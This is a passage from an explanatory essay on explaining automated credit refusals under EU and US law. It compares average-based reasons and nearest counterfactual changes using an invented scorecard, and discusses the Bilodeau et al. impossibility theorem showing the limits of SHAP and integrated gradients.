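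But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. The amended act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this would let a private lender keep using an older scoring system without explaining its decisions under Article 86. CK's right under the GDPR doesn't depend on these dates.

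### The American duty to give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. As Barocas and colleagues explain, lenders usually give no more than four. They must disclose the actual reasons and can't leave out a principal one. A sample form includes wording such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

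The reasons can be vague. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Barocas and colleagues point out that such a reason may not tell the applicant whether a longer or shorter period would help. If a model favoured people who had spent two to four years in their job over those who had spent five or more, "length of employment" could be a valid reason for refusing someone new to their job or someone who had been there for many years.

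Regulation B doesn't define a principal reason, but its official commentary, first published in 1985, suggests two ways to find one. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average, taken either from all applicants or only from those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average become the reasons. Barocas and colleagues say it isn't clear whether lenders use these methods.

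They also argue that every explanation that highlights a few features needs a common scale for comparing them. This is a serious problem when searching for the nearest change, but much less of one here, because a scorecard that adds up points already converts years and dollars into points. The lender can therefore compare shortfalls directly, though the averages still depend on who applied. For such a scorecard, a feature's shortfall from the average of all applicants is its SHAP value with random draws, with the sign reversed.

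### One applicant, three reasons

An invented scorecard shows how much the method matters. The pass mark is 110 points, and the applicant scores 100. She earns 40,000 a year, has been in her job for two years and has missed three payments.

| Factor | Rule | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 points per thousand | 80 | 90 | 94 |
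| Current job | 10 points per year | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Missed payments | 60 points, less 20 for each | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 180 | 112 |

The two methods in the commentary give different first reasons. She falls furthest short on missed payments (by 40 points) when compared with all applicants, but on income (by 14 points) when compared with those who just pass. Many of those who just pass have also missed payments and changed jobs recently, but they make up for it by earning more.

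The search for a nearest change gives a third answer. She needs 10 more points, which she could get from 5 thousand more in income, one more year in her job or one fewer missed payment. Dividing each change by the median absolute deviation of its feature makes them comparable. If those deviations are 10 thousand, 3 years and 1 payment, the distances are 0.5, 0.33 and 1, so the nearest change is one more year in her job. If incomes were twice as spread out, the income change would have a distance of 0.25 and would be the nearest instead.

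Barocas and colleagues link the two approaches to different purposes. A comparison with an average justifies the refusal by showing what counted most against the applicant, while a nearest change gives advice about what to do next. Suppose an applicant's missed payments were her worst mark, but one more year in her job would be enough for approval. If the lender tells her only about the extra year, she won't learn that the missed payments counted most, and if it mentions only the missed payments, she may think she has to repair her record first.

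The American rules don't clearly favour either purpose. The law's drafters wanted rejected applicants to learn where their credit status was deficient, which suits a comparison with others. They also expected the reasons to educate applicants, which either kind of explanation could do.

### Changing one fact changes others

A change that would reverse a decision if nothing else changed can fail when the applicant acts on it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who is advised to raise their income and does so by changing jobs, which also reduces their length of employment. In the invented scorecard, 5 thousand more income would be enough on its own for the applicant to pass. But if she gets it by taking a new job, she gains 10 points for income and loses 20 for length of employment, leaving her with 90. She would need a raise of 15 thousand to pass on her first day in the new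 job.

Staying in her current job could work better than the explanation implies. After six months and a raise of 2.5 thousand, she would have 85 points for income and 25 for her job, exactly the 110 she needs. Neither change would be enough by itself. If an old missed payment dropped off her record in the meantime, she would gain another 20 points.

An explanation that leaves out a feature can also cause harm. An applicant told only to earn more and owe less isn't warned against changing jobs, and may not know that the lender considers length of employment. The lender can't easily fix this by tailoring its advice, because it doesn't know whether the applicant is ill, has a new baby or plans to return to college. Collecting that information would intrude on the applicant's privacy.

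The advice also depends on which loan the lender chooses to explain, because loans come with different interest rates. A lender could explain how to qualify for an expensive loan, and the applicant might never find out that different changes could have led to a cheaper one. The lender may also retrain its model while the applicant is following the advice, so Wachter and colleagues proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender has to keep.

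These objections apply more to advice for applicants than to evidence about a decision. A court can test whether an applicant's job history affected a refusal by changing that one entry and rerunning the model, even if nobody could change it alone in real life. But an applicant deciding what to do also needs a prediction of how changing one entry would affect her others, which the scoring model doesn't provide.

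### Answering legal questions without opening the model

Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued in 2017 that this kind of probing can provide most of the explanations that the law requires. They distinguish explanation from transparency. Nobody asks a human decision-maker for an account of the signals in their neurons, and a court doesn't need the equivalent from a computer. It needs an answer to at least one of three questions:

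- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

For the first question, they suggest varying the inputs to find which have the greatest effect. For the second, an investigator changes the factor in dispute, such as race, and runs the model again. If the decision changes and the law forbids using race, they consider that a sufficient explanation. The court doesn't need to know whether bad data or a bad algorithm was responsible, though the company may want to. The company's formula stays secret.

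The argument is strongest for the second question, because the dispute specifies the change. The first question requires ranking the inputs, and the ranking depends on how far the investigator moves each one, as it did for the loan score. The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert requested could help with the third question, although the judges would have to weigh those people's privacy.

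Probing also requires good records. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that computer systems don't automatically store the information needed to reconstruct a decision, so designers have to plan to record it. In CK's case, rerunning a model that gives her a good score wouldn't explain a refusal that came from a different calculation. An investigator needs the version of the model and the data that produced the refusal.

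The records may also have to include information that the lender would rather not collect. If nobody has recorded applicants' ages, an investigator can't tell which other features are proxies for age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want the law to let companies collect protected attributes for testing and to forbid other uses of them. Some inputs are also difficult to change. To test whether a security camera's software depends on sex, someone would need two faces that differ only in sex.

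Barocas and colleagues warn that probing can also expose a secret, because a company that answers enough questions about possible changes will eventually reveal its model. Four runs that return the points are enough to reveal the invented scorecard, one for the original applicant and one after changing each of the three entries. The company runs less risk if only the court or the authority sees those runs, as the EU judgment allows.

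### Does a SHAP value answer the court's question?

A company could instead give CK a list of SHAP values, showing which entries put her below the average and by how much. That is close to what the American commentary recommends. But in the EU judgment, the court suggested explaining what would have happened if her data had been different, and a SHAP value can be a poor guide to that.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how poor it can be. Their theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if the importance scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction:

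Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ), each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. Together they imply that, for such a model,

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

This formula contains the output at the applicant's value and the average output over everybody, but not what happens when the value changes slightly.

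A model with one feature is enough to see the problem. Suppose a lender scores people only on years in their job, and the applicant has been in hers for four years. Half of the people in the comparison data have one year, and the other half have ten. Here are four possible models:

| Model | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 10 years | SHAP value at 4 years | Effect of one more year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
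| A | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 0 | +10 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 180 | −50 | +10 |

The applicant scores 50 under every model. Under A, B and C the average score is also 50, so her SHAP value is zero, although another year would raise her score under A, lower it under B and leave it unchanged under C. Model D gives the same scores as A from one to five years, but her SHAP value under D is −50, only because people with ten years score much higher, which raises the average.

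An applicant who knows only that her job history has a SHAP value of zero can't tell whether to stay in her job, or even whether the lender used her job history, which had an effect under A and B but not under C. The EU judgment requires companies to let people understand which of their data was used, so a company that listed only the features with large SHAP values could leave out data it has to disclose.

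### What the theorem assumes

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a test between two possible behaviours of the model near a person's value, such as rising and falling. The user sees the importance scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. The test's sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is the chance of recognising the first. Both refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. The theorem is

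specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip gets 50% on both, and always choosing the same answer gets 100% on one and 0% on the other. No way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to do better.

The proof works like the table. For any behaviour near the person's value and any importance score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by adjusting its behaviour farther away. This requires that some of the comparison data lie outside the neighbourhood of the person's value, and that the set of possible models is rich enough to include these constructions. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear formulas aren't.

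The theorem also requires a feature that varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, so it doesn't cover a yes-or-no feature such as the race column in the law-school data. If such a feature adds a fixed amount to the score, anyone who knows its prevalence can calculate that amount from the SHAP value, using the formula from the census example. SHAP is therefore more informative about a change of race in a simple model than about a small change of income in a complicated one.

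Bilodeau and colleagues also criticise a study of cancer trials for taking Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Dropping a criterion is a yes-or-no change, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover this case. The interpretation is still unsafe, because a criterion could raise the estimated risk when combined with some criteria and lower it with others, and these effects could average out to zero.

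Because a worst-case result doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues considered simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a bell curve. At x = 1, and for a certain range of comparison data, the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

### Tests on trained networks

They also tested neural networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and shellfish, and three contained small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. They then moved one non-categorical feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They used the network's actual responses to check two conclusions a user might draw from an importance score, that raising the feature raises the output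 and that the output is unusually sensitive to the feature.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method did much better than guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

The first test makes SHAP look worse than it has to. Under this test, a higher SHAP value means that raising the feature will raise the output. But the applicant with 100 points has a SHAP value of −10 for income because she earns less than average, and more income would still help her. With a linear formula, a user can find the right direction by checking whether the applicant is above or below the average, unless she is exactly at it. The test omits this step, so SHAP could appear no better than guessing even when the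 model is a simple sum.

This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did better when Bilodeau and colleagues compared each case with the lowest feature values instead of the average. No case can be below the minimum, so the sign is easier to interpret. They defend their test by citing published work that uses the scores in this way. The test is therefore good evidence against a common practice, but weaker evidence about how much a careful user could learn from the same scores.

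A defender of SHAP can also reply that it was never meant to predict the effect of a change. It divides the gap between one prediction and the average, and the theorem doesn't show that it does this badly. That is fair, but it means giving up the use that matters most to someone who wants to know what would have led to a different decision. Another possible defense is that real training might rarely produce models like B and D. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't rule this out, and their experiments only partly settle it because of how they interpret the scores.

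### Running the model again

The simplest way to find out what a change would do is to make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this takes when the user wants to know whether a model responds to a feature at all within a distance δ of its current value. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user cares about changes of at least ε. If the user tries n random values, the chance of detecting such a change is

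1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The test never gives a false positive, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. That takes a lot of computation for a large model but very little for an ordinary credit-scoring model.

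CK's case would need far fewer runs, because a court can ask about particular changes. An expert with access to the actual model could vary each item of her data separately and report the smallest change, if any, that would have reversed the refusal. For the invented applicant, the report would list 5 thousand more in income, one more year in her job, or one fewer missed payment. The expert doesn't need a distance function, because each change is kept in its own unit and the applicant can judge which is smallest.

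Such a list would miss changes that work only in combination, like the six months and the small raise. It would also be empty for an applicant too far below the pass mark for any single change to be enough. The expert could then report how much each change would raise the score, but would have to choose how far to change each item.
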